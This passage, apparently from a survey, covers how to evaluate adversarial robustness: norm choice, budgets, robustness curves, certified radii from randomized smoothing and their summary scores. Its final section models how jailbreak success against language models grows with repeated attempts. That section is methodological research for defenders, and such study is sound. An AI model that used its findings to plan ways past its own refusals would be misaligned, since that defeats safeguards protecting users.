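- for ℓ∞, the sum of the absolute weights.

Changing the norm stretches or compresses a linear classifier's curve without altering its shape. The curves of two classifiers can stretch by different amounts, which can reverse their ranking. For example, the point (1, 0.5) is at distance 1 in ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ from the decision boundary of a classifier with weights (1, 0) and b = 0. A second classifier with weights (1, 1) and b = 0 has a weighted sum of 1.5 at that point, so its distance is 1.5 in ℓ1, about 1.06 in ℓ2 and 0.75 in ℓ∞. The second classifier is therefore harder to fool than the first under ℓ1 and ℓ2 but easier under ℓ∞.

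When the decision boundary is curved, the choice of norm can change the shape of the curve of error against budget. Göpfert and colleagues placed points around a parabola, all at an ℓ2 distance of 1 from it. The ℓ2 error jumped from 0 to 1 at a single budget, whereas the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ errors rose in several steps.

Robustness in one norm implies some robustness in the others, but usually too little to be useful. A change's ℓ∞ size is never larger than its ℓ2 or ℓ1 size, so a model that withstands every ℓ∞ change of 8/255 (about 0.03) also withstands every ℓ2 or ℓ1 change of that size. But the standard budgets are 0.5 for ℓ2 and 12 for ℓ1, which are about 16 and 380 times larger.

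### Training fitted to one budget

Adversarial training requires its own budget, which limits how strongly it alters the training images. If the goal is low robust error at that budget, then once an image's distance to the decision boundary exceeds the budget, moving the boundary further away doesn't reduce the error. Training may therefore leave many images at distances just above the budget. The robustness curve would then fall slowly up to the training budget and steeply after it.

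Risse and colleagues saw a bend of this kind in two models, one for handwritten digits (MNIST) and one for pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST). Both were trained at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1, and both curves changed slope at about 0.1. Risse and colleagues treat the bend only as a possible sign of overfitting to the budget. Reporting a curve cannot prevent such overfitting, but it can reveal what a single figure at 0.1 would hide.

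*Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) compares three Fashion-MNIST models, one with ordinary training and two with adversarial training at budgets of 0.1 and 0.2. The model trained at 0.2 kept substantial robustness at higher budgets, but robustness generally did not transfer from one budget to another. The paper attributes this to the mismatch between training and test budgets.

Leaderboards can have this problem because Croce and colleagues deliberately test models under the threat model they were trained for. This is fair to developers, but it measures each model where its training should help most. An evaluator can check for a bend by also measuring robust accuracy slightly above the standard budget, for example at 10/255 and 12/255.

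### More attack steps at the same budget

A ranking can also change when ε stays the same but the attack gets more computing time. In *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 42 pretrained image encoders, which are networks that turn pictures into features. They added a simple classifier to each encoder and attacked 994 images at an ℓ2 budget of 0.25, first with 10 steps of projected gradient descent and then with 200.

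The encoder ViT-B/16 still classified 60.1% of its originally correct images correctly after 10 attack steps, but only 8.4% after 200. Over the same increase in steps, DINO ViT-S/16 fell by only 2.0 percentage points. Of the 42 encoders, 17 fell by at least 20 points. The share of images an encoder still classified correctly at 10 steps did not predict how far it would fall by 200. The rank correlation between the two was −0.006, where 0 means no relationship.

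A ranking reversal caused by extra attack steps means something different from one caused by a larger ε. A larger ε allows changes that the attacker could not make before, so true robust accuracy can fall. Extra steps only correct an overestimate of that accuracy, but they raised the attack time for the 42 encoders from 2.15 to 41.03 GPU-hours.

Huang and colleagues propose a less compute-intensive way to decide which models need the longer test. For each image, they measure how much one gradient step and the full 10-step attack each lower the margin between the correct class and its closest rival. They divide the difference between these two drops by the drop that the gradient predicts, and call the result drift. If the gradient predicts a drop of 2, one step achieves 1.2 and ten steps achieve 2.2, the drift is (2.2 − 1.2) / 2 = 0.5. High drift means that the attack gained a lot after the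 first step, so it may gain more from running beyond ten steps.

Encoders' median drift had a rank correlation of 0.811 with their later loss, and 0.882 in a separate group of encoders. If an evaluator could run the 200-step test on only 11 encoders, choosing those with the highest drift would find 11 of the 17 fragile ones, while choosing by 10-step survival would find five. Drift is useful for deciding which encoders to test further, but the final comparison still has to use the longer attack.

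The ranking of attacks also depends on the budget. Cinà and colleagues warn that an attack can do well at one ε and poorly at others, so the best attack at 8/255 may not be the best at other budgets.

### Choosing the range of budgets

If the order of two models depends on the budget, an evaluator has to decide which budgets matter. The data set an upper limit. Risse and colleagues measured the smallest ℓ∞ distance between any two images from different classes, on a scale where each colour value runs from 0 to 1:

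| Dataset | Smallest distance between classes |
|---|---|
| MNIST, handwritten digits | 0.88 |
| Fashion-MNIST, clothing | 0.36 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.27 |
| German traffic signs | 0.07 |

No classifier can be both perfectly accurate and perfectly robust once the budget reaches half the distance between the closest two images from different classes. The midpoint between them is then within the attacker's reach from both sides, and a classifier can't give it two labels. Risse and colleagues conclude that the trade-off between accuracy and robustness starts at the full distance, where an attacker could turn one image into the other. Half the distance is about 34/255 for CIFAR-10 but only 9/255 for the traffic signs, so a budget of 0.3, common for MNIST, would make no sense for either. Because these limits come from the closest pair in each dataset, they don't show where typical images become ambiguous.

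The change to an input must also leave its true label the same. Croce and colleagues give this as the reason for the standard budgets, but Liang and colleagues object that it would support other values too, and they found no rigorous justification for the usual choices in earlier work. The objection is sound, because if one budget preserves the label, any smaller budget does too. The requirement rules out budgets that are too large, but it doesn't determine which of the others to use.

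A norm also does not match human judgement exactly. Göpfert and colleagues point out that people's ability to notice a change depends on the picture, so a budget that is invisible on one image may be obvious on another. Where possible, an evaluator should check that people still give the original label to images altered at the largest budgets in the range.

A budget can also be too large to distinguish between models. Liang and colleagues examined an earlier test that set a budget of 0.5 in perceptual distance, which compares the features a neural network extracts from two images. On the model they examined, all 85 sample images had minimal distances far below 0.5, and their own attack succeeded on every image in the full validation set at that budget. If other models did as badly, they would all tie at zero. Huang and colleagues avoided this by choosing budgets at which the 10-step attack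 failed on some images. That choice is sensible for comparing models, but it does not show that real attackers face the same limit.

The attacker's constraints determine which part of the remaining range matters. An attacker who has to get a picture past a human reviewer can make only small changes, while one attacking an automatic filter that nobody checks can make much larger ones. If the attacker's limit is known, the evaluator should compare robust accuracy at that limit, because it already covers all smaller changes. In the 2020 CIFAR-10 results, adversarial training would be the better choice against an attacker limited to 1/255, and KW against one who can reach 4/255. The limit is usually uncertain, so the evaluator should compare the curves over all its plausible values. If one model leads throughout, the exact limit does not affect the choice.

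The same reasoning applies to the type of change, since real attackers are not limited to small norm-bounded changes. MultiRobustBench tests CIFAR-10 defences against nine types of attack, including warping and recolouring, at 20 strengths each.

### The case for a fixed budget

Despite these problems, a single standard budget has advantages. When Croce and colleagues set up RobustBench, the field had more than 3,000 papers and no clear record of which defences worked. They ran the same attacks at the same budgets on every model, independently of its developers, so developers could not choose a budget that made their model look good. The testing also took less computation because AutoAttack runs each attack only on the images that the model still classified correctly after the previous ones.

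Testing at one budget is enough to expose a defence that does not work at all. For example, four published models on the current CIFAR-10 leaderboard have robust accuracies below 2% at 8/255. A fixed budget also shows progress over time. An influential adversarially trained model from 2018 scores 44.04%, and the current leader, from 2024, scores 73.71%.

Which model ranked first depended on the strength of the attack. The second-place model adds MeanSparse, a step that suppresses small variations in internal features, to the leading network. Its robust accuracy under AutoAttack was 75.28%, which would have put it first, but an attack adapted to the added step lowered the figure to 73.10%, below the leader. On the leaderboard for CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, another MeanSparse model fell from 44.78% to 42.25%, just behind the original network's 42.66%. Running AutoAttack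 alone across many budgets could have missed both corrections, so an evaluator with limited time may learn more from a better attack at one budget than from a weaker attack at ten budgets.

The strongest empirical argument for a fixed budget is that Scionis and colleagues observed only one pair of models whose ℓ∞ curves crossed beyond the standard budget. If that is typical, the ranking of models at 8/255 on CIFAR-10 or 4/255 on ImageNet is a fair guide to their ranking at larger ℓ∞ budgets, though not at smaller ones or in other norms.

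But their count may be too low. At 8/255, C6 had a robust accuracy of 66.7%, behind two other CIFAR-10 models with 67.9% and 67.8%. Yet the area under C6's whole ℓ∞ curve was the largest of all 20, so C6 must be ahead of each of them at some other budget.

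## Compressing the curve into one number

The area under a robustness curve, the measure on which C6 came first, equals the model's average minimal adversarial distance. An input with distance d adds 1/n to the height of the curve at every budget below d, and nothing from d onwards. It therefore adds a strip of height 1/n and width d to the area. Adding up the strips gives

∫₀^∞ ρ(ε) dε = (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ) / n.

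In the ten-image example, the distances add up to 61/255, so the area is 6.1/255. If the evaluator stops at a budget E, any distance above E counts as E, and the area is the mean of min(d, E). With E = 8/255, the images at 9/255, 12/255 and 15/255 each count as 8/255, and the area falls to 4.9/255.

Dividing the area by E gives the chance of a correct answer on a random input when the attacker's budget is equally likely to be anything from 0 to E. In the example, that chance is 4.9/8, or 61%. An evaluator who reports only the area assumes that all budgets in the range matter equally and that an extra unit of distance counts the same on every input.

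Suppose half of one model's inputs are at distance 0 and half at distance 12, while all of another model's inputs are at distance 6.

| Measure | Half at 0, half at 12 | All at 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Robust accuracy at budget 0 | 50% | 100% |
| Robust accuracy at budget 4 | 50% | 100% |
| Robust accuracy at budget 8 | 50% | 0% |
| Mean distance (whole area) | 6 | 6 |
| Area up to a budget of 8 | 4 | 6 |

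The two models tie on mean distance, although the first gets half its inputs wrong with no attack and the second gets every input wrong at a budget of 8. Stopping the curve at 8 breaks the tie in favour of the second model, because the first model's robustness beyond 8 no longer counts. The choice of range can therefore decide the result. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Performance Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks*, use the area under the curve to compare attacks whose success curves cross, and ask evaluators to state the range.

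The median distance is the budget at which the model fails on half its inputs, which is 5.5 in the ten-image example. If an attack fails on one image, that image has no recorded distance, which hardly affects the median but makes the mean impossible to calculate. The area up to E can still be calculated by counting that image's distance as E. But the median doesn't reflect how badly the model does on its worst inputs. If the distances of 1, 2 and 3 all dropped to 0, the median would still be 5.5, while the mean would fall from 6.1 to 5.5.

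### The Defense Optimality Index

Scionis and colleagues use the area to rank models. For each image, they take the largest minimal distance that any model in their pool achieved. The curve drawn from these distances is the *defence frontier*, and it describes an imaginary model that is as robust on every image as the best real one. The *Defense Optimality Index* (DOI) is

DOI = area under the model's curve / area under the defence frontier.

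Both areas cover budgets from 0 to the point where the frontier reaches zero. Scionis and colleagues use the same limit for every model so that the areas are comparable. This limit is the largest distance in the pool, so it doesn't truncate any curve. By the area identity, the DOI is the model's mean distance divided by the frontier's. The denominator is the same for every model, so ranking models by DOI gives the same order as ranking them by mean distance.

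The two models in the table therefore tie on the DOI as well. The larger of their distances is 12 on half the inputs and 6 on the other half, so the frontier's mean is 9 and each model scores 6/9, or 67%. Adding a third model with a distance of 12 on every input to the pool would lower both scores to 50%, even though neither model had changed. To limit this problem, Scionis and colleagues released a fixed reference pool.

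Stronger attacks can also raise or lower the scores. When Scionis and colleagues increased the number of queries per image from 4,000 to 12,000 under the ℓ0 norm, one CIFAR-10 model's score fell from 60.3% to 56.8% and another's rose from 60.8% to 64.6%. More queries can't increase a measured distance, so the second score rose only because the frontier fell faster than the model's curve. The rankings were steadier than the scores, with six of the eight combinations of norm and dataset keeping the same order at 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries.

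The index avoids the choice of a single budget, but it can give very different models similar scores. The two pairs of models whose curves cross beyond the standard budget have almost equal scores. On CIFAR-10 under ℓ2, the model with the 11-point lead at that budget has a DOI of 59.5%, against 60.4% for the other model. On ImageNet under ℓ∞, the model with the 9-point lead has a DOI of 75.0%, against 74.1%. In each pair, a model's gains on one side of the crossing roughly cancel its losses on the other. Scionis and colleagues warn that the area doesn't show whether a model is more robust to small changes or to large ones, and they advise users to consider which part of the curve matters for their application.

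### Randomized smoothing and certified curves

Certification methods can also produce a distance for each input, the certified radius. The most widely used method for large networks is *randomized smoothing*, for which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the standard guarantee. The smoothed classifier adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of the input, runs an ordinary classifier on each copy and returns the most common answer. If p_A is the probability of that answer, no change with an ℓ2 size below

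R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A)

can alter it. The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. It gives 0 for a probability of 0.5, about 1.28 for 0.9 and 2.33 for 0.99. With σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.9, the certified radius is 0.64.

An attacker who changes the input by δ shifts every noisy copy by δ. The proof uses the worst classifier consistent with p_A, which has a flat boundary between the classes, perpendicular to δ. For that classifier, the probability of the original answer falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ), which stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖ is less than σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

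This formula gives no radius when p_A is below one half, because it assumes the worst case, in which all the other noisy copies fall in one rival class. Delattre, Caillon and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing*, point out that a version using the runner-up's probability can certify some of these inputs. But that version requires confidence limits for several classes at once, and the simpler formula is more common.

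Evaluators have to estimate p_A by sampling. Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies to pick the likely class and another 100,000 to calculate a lower limit for p_A with 99.9% confidence. If the limit was not above one half, the procedure abstained. Sampling also caps the radius, because even if all N copies get the same answer, the lower limit is only α^(1/N), where α is the accepted risk of error, here 0.001. For N = 100,000, the largest possible radius is about 3.8σ. That many samples took Cohen and colleagues 110 seconds per ImageNet image, and *RRISE* (2026) puts the time for 50,000 images at over 1,500 GPU-hours.

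A certified-accuracy curve plots certified accuracy against the radius, with abstentions counted as failures. The curve declines gradually and then drops to zero at the sampling ceiling. Cohen and colleagues reported these results on ImageNet, choosing the best noise level for each radius:

| ℓ2 radius | Accuracy without an attack | Certified accuracy | Best σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% | 49% | 0.25 |
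| 1.0 | 57% | 37% | 0.50 |
| 2.0 | 57% | 19% | 0.50 |
| 3.0 | 44% | 12% | 1.00 |

More noise makes larger radii possible but lowers accuracy at small ones, so certified accuracy curves for different noise levels often cross. A certified radius is useful only if it covers the attacks of interest. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) certifies ℓ2 radii of 0.05 and 0.15, but notes that an ℓ∞ attack with a budget of 0.05 can produce changes with an ℓ2 norm of about 0.19 to 0.26.

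### The average certified radius

In *MACER*, Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2020) introduced the *average certified radius*, which summarizes a certified-accuracy curve in one number. It is the mean certified radius over all test inputs, counting misclassified inputs as zero, and it equals the area under the curve. They adopted it because two models are hard to compare unless one is better at every radius. On CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.25, their model had higher certified accuracy than an adversarially trained one at radius 0 (81% to 74%) but lower at radius 0.75 (43% to 47%). Their model had the higher average certified radius, 0.556 to 0.538.

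A reasonable argument for the score is that a developer can't raise the average simply by adding noise. *Certified Adversarial Robustness Within Multiple Perturbation Bounds* (2023) points out that extra noise enlarges some radii but also causes more wrong answers, which count as zero.

Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) argue in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* that researchers should stop using this metric. They reviewed 13 papers on smoothing published at leading conferences between 2020 and 2024. Seven used average certified radius to claim that their method was the best, even though it did not improve certified accuracy at every radius.

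Their first objection is a theorem that a classifier that always gives the same answer can exceed any score if the evaluator draws enough samples. With K classes, the most common class makes up at least 1/K of the data. A classifier that always predicts this class is right on all of those inputs, and noise never changes its answer, so p_A = 1. Each of those inputs gets the largest radius that sampling allows, σΦ⁻¹(α^(1/N)), so the average radius is at least 1/K of that. The radius grows without limit as the number of samples, N, increases.

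The growth is extremely slow, though. With ten equally common classes and σ = 1, the constant classifier would need about 10²⁴ samples per image to reach an average of 1. At the usual 100,000 samples it scores about 0.38, well below the 0.534 that Sun and colleagues measured for the weakest trained CIFAR-10 model at that noise level. A fixed cut-off E would also remove the problem, because with K equally common classes the constant classifier could score at most E/K.

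The second objection is more relevant in practice because it concerns ordinary numbers of samples. Sun and colleagues consider a task with two equally common classes and σ = 1. They compare a constant classifier, which is right on only half the inputs, with one that is right on every input and has p_A = 0.9 on each.

| Samples per input | Constant classifier | Classifier with p_A = 0.9 throughout |
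|---|---|---|
| 50 | **0.565** | 0.544 |
| 100 | 0.750 | **0.756** |
| 200 | **0.913** | 0.909 |

The order reverses twice, although neither classifier changes. Beyond 200 samples the constant classifier stays ahead, since the other's average cannot exceed 1.28. The example relies on there being only two classes. With ten, the constant classifier would be far behind at all three sample sizes. But the example shows that the ranking can depend on N, which reflects the evaluator's computing effort and is unrelated to the attacker's budget.

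### Easy inputs and hard inputs

The average also increases much more with progress on easy inputs than with progress on hard ones, because Φ⁻¹ is very steep near 1. Raising p_A from 0.99 to 0.999, which takes nine more correct answers per 1,000 noisy copies, increases the certified radius from about 2.3σ to 3.0σ. For an input that the classifier always got wrong, p_A has to rise from 0 to 0.76 for the same gain, because the radius stays at zero until p_A passes 0.5.

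The formula correctly counts the two gains as equal because they add the same radius, but making a safe input safer may matter less than making an unsafe one safe. Against an attacker limited to a change of 0.5σ, the first gain has no benefit because the image was already secure.

Sun and colleagues then tested whether training methods with higher scores sacrificed performance on hard inputs, using Gaussian training, which trains on noisy images, as the baseline. On CIFAR-10, the newer methods left more images with p_A close to 1 but also more with p_A close to 0. The size of the training gradient, a rough measure of how much each image influences the model, also suggested a shift toward easy images. At σ = 0.5, the average gradient for easy images was 0.45 times that for hard images under Gaussian training and 4.28 times under CAT-RS, the best-scoring earlier method.

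To see how far this bias could go, Sun and colleagues designed a method that openly favours easy images. They started with Gaussian training and made three changes:

- They discarded every training image whose p_A was still below a threshold of 0.4 or 0.5 after 60 or 70 of the 150 training rounds.
- They showed the remaining images more often if their certified radius was larger.
- They replaced random noise on easy images with noise of the same size that was more likely to cause an error.

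At σ = 1.0 the method discarded 42% of the CIFAR-10 training images and set a record for average certified radius.

| Training method, σ = 1.0 | Average certified radius | Accuracy at radius 0 | At 0.5 | At 1.0 | At 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian training | 0.534 | 51.5% | 36.5% | 23.8% | 6.0% |
| CAT-RS | 0.815 | 43.2% | 37.2% | 31.0% | 19.3% |
| Method that discards hard images | 0.844 | 42.0% | 36.5% | 31.1% | 20.6% |

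The record model scores 58% higher than the Gaussian one, but its accuracy at radius 0 is 9.5 percentage points lower. Sun and colleagues give the example of a face recognition system that could score well while consistently failing to learn some difficult faces.

The record is less secure at lower noise levels. The new method beat CAT-RS by only 0.002 at σ = 0.25 and 0.003 at σ = 0.5, and its mean over three repeat runs at σ = 0.25 was slightly below the CAT-RS score. On ImageNet it achieved 85% to 97% of the improvement that the best earlier methods had made over Gaussian training, so it did not set a record there.

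Discarding hard images only sometimes lowered accuracy at radius 0. When Sun and colleagues made only that change at σ = 0.5, the average certified radius rose from 0.525 to 0.627, and certified accuracy improved at every radius, including 0. The altered noise therefore caused most of the loss at radius 0 for that σ. At σ = 1.0, discarding images alone reduced accuracy at radius 0 from 51.5% to 46.8%.

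The higher scores reflect real progress, as Sun and colleagues accept. At a radius of 2.0, CAT-RS certifies more than three times as many images as Gaussian training, so someone facing large attacks could sensibly choose it despite its lower accuracy at radius 0. The problem is that the average certified radius doesn't show this trade-off.

### Reporting the distribution instead

If evaluators all use the same N and α, Sun and colleagues recommend reporting the best certified accuracy at each radius, whatever noise level achieves it. If N and α vary, they recommend publishing the distribution of p_A over the test inputs, measured with a large N such as 100,000. Anyone can then work out an expected certified-accuracy curve for other settings without running the model again.

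For example, someone with a small device might want to certify a radius of 0.5 with only 100 samples, α = 0.01 and σ = 1. An input needs a p_A of at least 0.81 to reach that radius. In the published distribution for Sun and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model, 31.6% of inputs meet that threshold, so that is the expected certified accuracy.

At the same noise level, one model is better than another in every setting if a larger share of its inputs has p_A of at least p, for every p from 0.5 to 1. Often neither model passes this test. At σ = 0.5, the method that discards hard images had the highest average certified radius but was the worst of the seven tested for p_A below 0.75. The distribution shows these conflicts, but the user still has to decide which radii matter.

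No direct rebuttal of the paper seems to have appeared, but *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) still uses the score to estimate how much certified radius an evaluator loses by drawing fewer samples. It writes the average as an integral of the radius over the distribution of p_A, which shows that the distribution contains all the information in the average and more.

Three members of the original team have since reported their main results radius by radius. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) uses one smoothed model to choose a noise level for each input and a second to classify the input at that level. It aims to perform well at both small and large radii, which no single noise level can do. On CIFAR-10, its relative improvements over earlier ways of varying the noise were 15.6%, 20.0% and 15.7% at radii of 0.5, 0.75 and 1.0. It needs about 60%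 more computation than standard smoothing at prediction time.

### When one number is enough

If one model's curve is above another's at every budget, the areas under the curves rank the models the same way, and the difference between the areas measures the average lead. Scionis and colleagues also allow their early-rejection rule to compare areas instead of whole curves, which can save time in a first screening. But if the curves cross, that version of the rule could reject a model that is better at the budgets that matter.

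A single score is also useful for choosing settings, as long as the final report includes the curve. *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression* (2026) selects one noise level for each method by maximising the area under its certified-accuracy curve or by minimising the average error. It then reports results at separate radii. At a radius of 0.15 pixels, its method kept 95% accuracy, while two alternatives fell to 39% and 2%. Readers could not have worked out this difference from the areas.

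An average over budgets is easiest to defend when the weights come from evidence about attackers. If three quarters of attackers have a budget of 4 and the rest have 8, the model with half its inputs at distance 0 and half at 12 is right 50% of the time. The model with every input at distance 6 is right 75% of the time, so it is the better choice even though the mean distances are equal. This calculation still weights all inputs equally, so a critical slice needs its own curve.

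## Attempts and compute as the budget for language models

For language models, the curve tracks *goals* instead of images. A goal is a harmful result the attacker wants, such as an answer to a request the model should refuse. The horizontal axis shows the attacker's effort, measured in attempts, calls to the model under attack (the *target*) or compute. The share of goals the attacker has not yet achieved corresponds to robust accuracy. The number of attempts a goal takes depends partly on chance, unlike an image's minimal adversarial distance, which is fixed.

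If every attempt at a goal succeeds with probability p, whatever happened on the others, then all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore

success within k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an attack with a 1% chance of success per attempt (p = 0.01). The chance of at least one success rises to about 60% within 90 attempts and about 98% within 400, although individual attempts become no more effective.

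### Goals of unequal difficulty

The formula applies to one goal at a time, and putting a test set's average success rate into it can give a badly wrong answer. Consider two test sets of 100 goals, each with an average success rate of 1% on the first attempt. If every goal in the first set has p = 0.01, an attacker who makes 100 attempts at each should achieve about 63 of them. If attempts at one goal in the second set always succeed and attempts at the other 99 always fail, the attacker still achieves only one goal after 100 attempts at each.

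Real test sets usually fall between these extremes. The table adds two cases in which p follows a Beta distribution, which covers the range from 0 to 1. The parameters α and β set its shape, and its mean is α / (α + β).

| How p varies across goals | 1 attempt | 100 attempts | 400 attempts | 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every goal has p = 0.01 | 1% | 63% | 98% | 100% |
| Beta with α = 1, β = 99 | 1% | 50% | 80% | 99% |
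| Beta with α = 0.1, β = 9.9 | 1% | 22% | 31% | 50% |
| One goal in 100 has p = 1, the rest have p = 0 | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |

For a given average p, the attacker's overall success rate is highest when all the goals are equally hard. The chance of success within k attempts rises steeply while p is small and then flattens, so goals with an above-average p raise the overall rate less than goals with a below-average p lower it. An evaluator who puts the average p into the formula will therefore overestimate success at larger budgets unless all the goals are equally hard.

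The remedy is to make many attempts at each goal and keep the counts separate. If an evaluator makes M attempts at a goal and s of them succeed, an unbiased estimate of success within k attempts is

1 − C(M − s, k) / C(M, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. This is the chance that k attempts picked at random from the M include at least one success. With 2 successes in 10 attempts, the estimate for k = 5 is 78%. But Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, point out that the estimate exists only for k up to M. To say anything about 1,000 attempts after making 100, an evaluator needs a model of how p varies.

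### Extrapolating with the Beta model

The simplest extrapolation puts each goal's observed success rate, s/M, into the k-attempt formula. This treats every goal without a success so far as impossible, so it tends to predict too few successes at large budgets. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, instead assume that p follows a Beta distribution across goals. The attack success rate after N attempts is then

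ASR(N) = 1 − B(α, β + N) / B(α, β).

B is the Beta function, B(α, β) = ∫₀¹ p^(α−1) (1 − p)^(β−1) dp. All N attempts at a goal fail with probability (1 − p)^N, and multiplying the integrand by (1 − p)^N adds N to β. The ratio is therefore the average share of goals not achieved after N attempts.

When N is large, the share of goals that survive N attempts is roughly a constant times N^(−α), a power law that falls slowly. With α = 0.4, 40% of the surviving goals remain after ten times as many attempts. By contrast, for a single goal with a per-attempt success probability of p = 0.01, going from 100 to 1,000 attempts cuts the chance of survival from 37% to 0.004%.

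Feng and colleagues find the α and β that best explain the success counts, then tie the curve to the success rate measured at the largest tested budget, n:

ASR(N) ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR(n)) × (n/N)^α.

If the attacker achieved 80% of goals in 100 attempts and α is 0.4, the predicted success rate at 1,000 attempts is 92%.

They tested the method on 159 harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark, using three attacks, two target models and two automated judges that decide whether a response is harmful. From 100 attempts per goal, they predicted the success rate at 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 points for the simpler extrapolation. The largest of the 12 errors was 6.05 points, on an attack with a measured success rate of 88.59%. These results are good evidence that the method works for tenfold extrapolation, but much weaker evidence that it works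 for a thousandfold one.

The same equation can be used to estimate how many attempts an attacker needs. For one attack on Llama-3.1-8B, Feng and colleagues predicted that 95% success would take 466 attempts, and it took 484. For another, they predicted 382 and it took 320. Their equation implies that risk grows slowly when α is small, although they describe a small α as a sign of rapid growth. Going from 80% to 95% success cuts the surviving goals from 20% to 5%, which takes 4 times as many attempts if α is 1 and 32 times as many if α is 0.4.

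Kazdan and colleagues also fit a Beta distribution to the counts, and criticise the more common method of fitting a straight line to the success rates on logarithmic scales. The points all come from the same attempts, so their errors are not independent, and some points are more precise than others. A line fitted at small budgets can also miss a slowly falling component that dominates at larger budgets. Suppose the share of goals that survive k attempts is 0.9/k + 0.1/k^0.2. A line through the values at 1 and 10 attempts would predict that 0.4% of goals survive 1,000 attempts, but the true share is 2.6%.

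The hardest goals determine the far end of the curve, so Kazdan and colleagues recommend making more attempts at goals with few successes. This clearly helped on some artificial data, but they found its benefit hard to isolate on real data.

### Where the power law comes from

The chance that every attempt at a given goal fails decreases exponentially with the number of attempts, but the average of this chance over goals often decreases as a power law. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, attribute this to the number of goals with a very small per-attempt success probability p. After k attempts, the attack has succeeded on most goals with p well above 1/k, and the remaining goals mainly have p below about 1/k. If the density of goals near p = 0 is proportional to p^(b−1), the share of goals with p below 1/k is proportional to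 k^(−b), which is a power law with exponent b.

Schaeffer and colleagues prove that such a density near zero is sufficient for a power law and, under mild assumptions, necessary. This explains an exception in earlier data, where success against Llama 3 8B rose faster than any power law. Every request had succeeded within the sampling budget, so there was no large group of requests with p close to zero.

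Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, cover both cases with one expression for the surviving share at large k:

surviving share ≈ C × k^(−ν) × e^(−μk).

C and ν depend on how many goals are nearly as safe as the safest ones. The quantity e^(−μ) is the probability of a safe answer that the safest goals approach on each attempt. If some goals come arbitrarily close to perfect safety, μ is zero and only the power law remains. If even the safest goals produce an unsafe answer on 1% of attempts, μ is about 0.01, and the exponential factor alone falls to about 0.00004 after 1,000 attempts. Halder and colleagues report exponential behaviour when a strong attack is used against a weaker model such as Llama-3.2-3B, and an approximate power law for a stronger commercial model.

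*Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) offers a less alarming explanation for the exponential ending. Any finite test set has a hardest goal, and once attacks have succeeded on nearly all the others, the curve follows that goal's own exponential decline. Biroli drew random subsets from a set of 400 requests and found that the exponential part started later in larger subsets, as one would expect if the size of the test set caused it. The exponential ending may therefore provide little evidence about harder goals outside the test set, and evaluators should not extrapolate it to them.

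Biroli also disputes the fixed exponent. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the exponent measured at each point on the curve rose from 0.33 at 30 attempts to 0.89 at 3,000. An evaluator who fixed it at its early value would predict too many surviving goals at large budgets. Biroli's alternative has five parameters and makes very small values of p rarer than the Beta model does. Both were fitted to at most 100 variations of each request and tested on up to 10,000. Biroli's predictions of the surviving share were typically off by a factor of 1.2, while the Beta model's were off by about 1.6 on one language model and 1.9 on another. This suggests that 100 attempts are too few to predict 10,000 with a Beta fit, but the two language models have only 3 and 7 billion parameters, so the result may not carry over to the largest ones.

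### Goals that never succeed

The Beta model predicts that success approaches 100% as attempts increase, because it assumes that no goal has p exactly zero. If a fifth of the goals are impossible, the real curve levels off at 80%. *A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws* (2024) allows for this by multiplying the success formula by a factor A, here 0.8.

Estimating A is difficult because a goal with p = 0.001 has a 90% chance of resisting all of the first 100 attempts, so it usually looks the same as an impossible one. Within 10,000 attempts, an attack would almost certainly succeed. Adding a group of impossible goals to the fit does not guarantee that it will match the data. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Depth, Not Breadth*. At 100 attempts, their fit gave 55.3%, 18.9% and 9.3% for three models, but the measured values were 67%, 22% and 15%, so they drew no conclusions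 about larger budgets.

Biroli treats a goal with no successes as a *censored* observation, which puts an upper limit on p but doesn't determine its value. This is the safer choice unless the evaluator has a separate reason to think the goal is impossible, such as a filter that blocks the request every time.

### Attackers who learn from failures

All these models assume that p stays the same from one attempt to the next. Many attacks revise the next prompt in light of the last refusal, so their chance of success changes as they go. If attempt j succeeds with probability pⱼ after the earlier ones have failed, the chance of success within k attempts is

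1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₖ).

Suppose an attacker has a 1% chance of success on each of the first ten attempts, then learns enough to have a 5% chance on each of the next ten. The attacker has a 46% chance of succeeding at least once in the 20 attempts. An evaluator who saw only the first ten attempts and assumed the chance stayed at 1% would predict 18%.

The chance of success can also fall, because a search may keep returning to an idea that doesn't work or the provider may suspend the attacker's account. An attack with a fixed list eventually runs out of prompts. In *Fair ASR*, He, Wen and colleagues (2026) tested lists of five or eight prompts, using each prompt once with the target's randomness turned off. More calls would have repeated the same exchanges, so the success rate after 100 calls is the same as after the last prompt.

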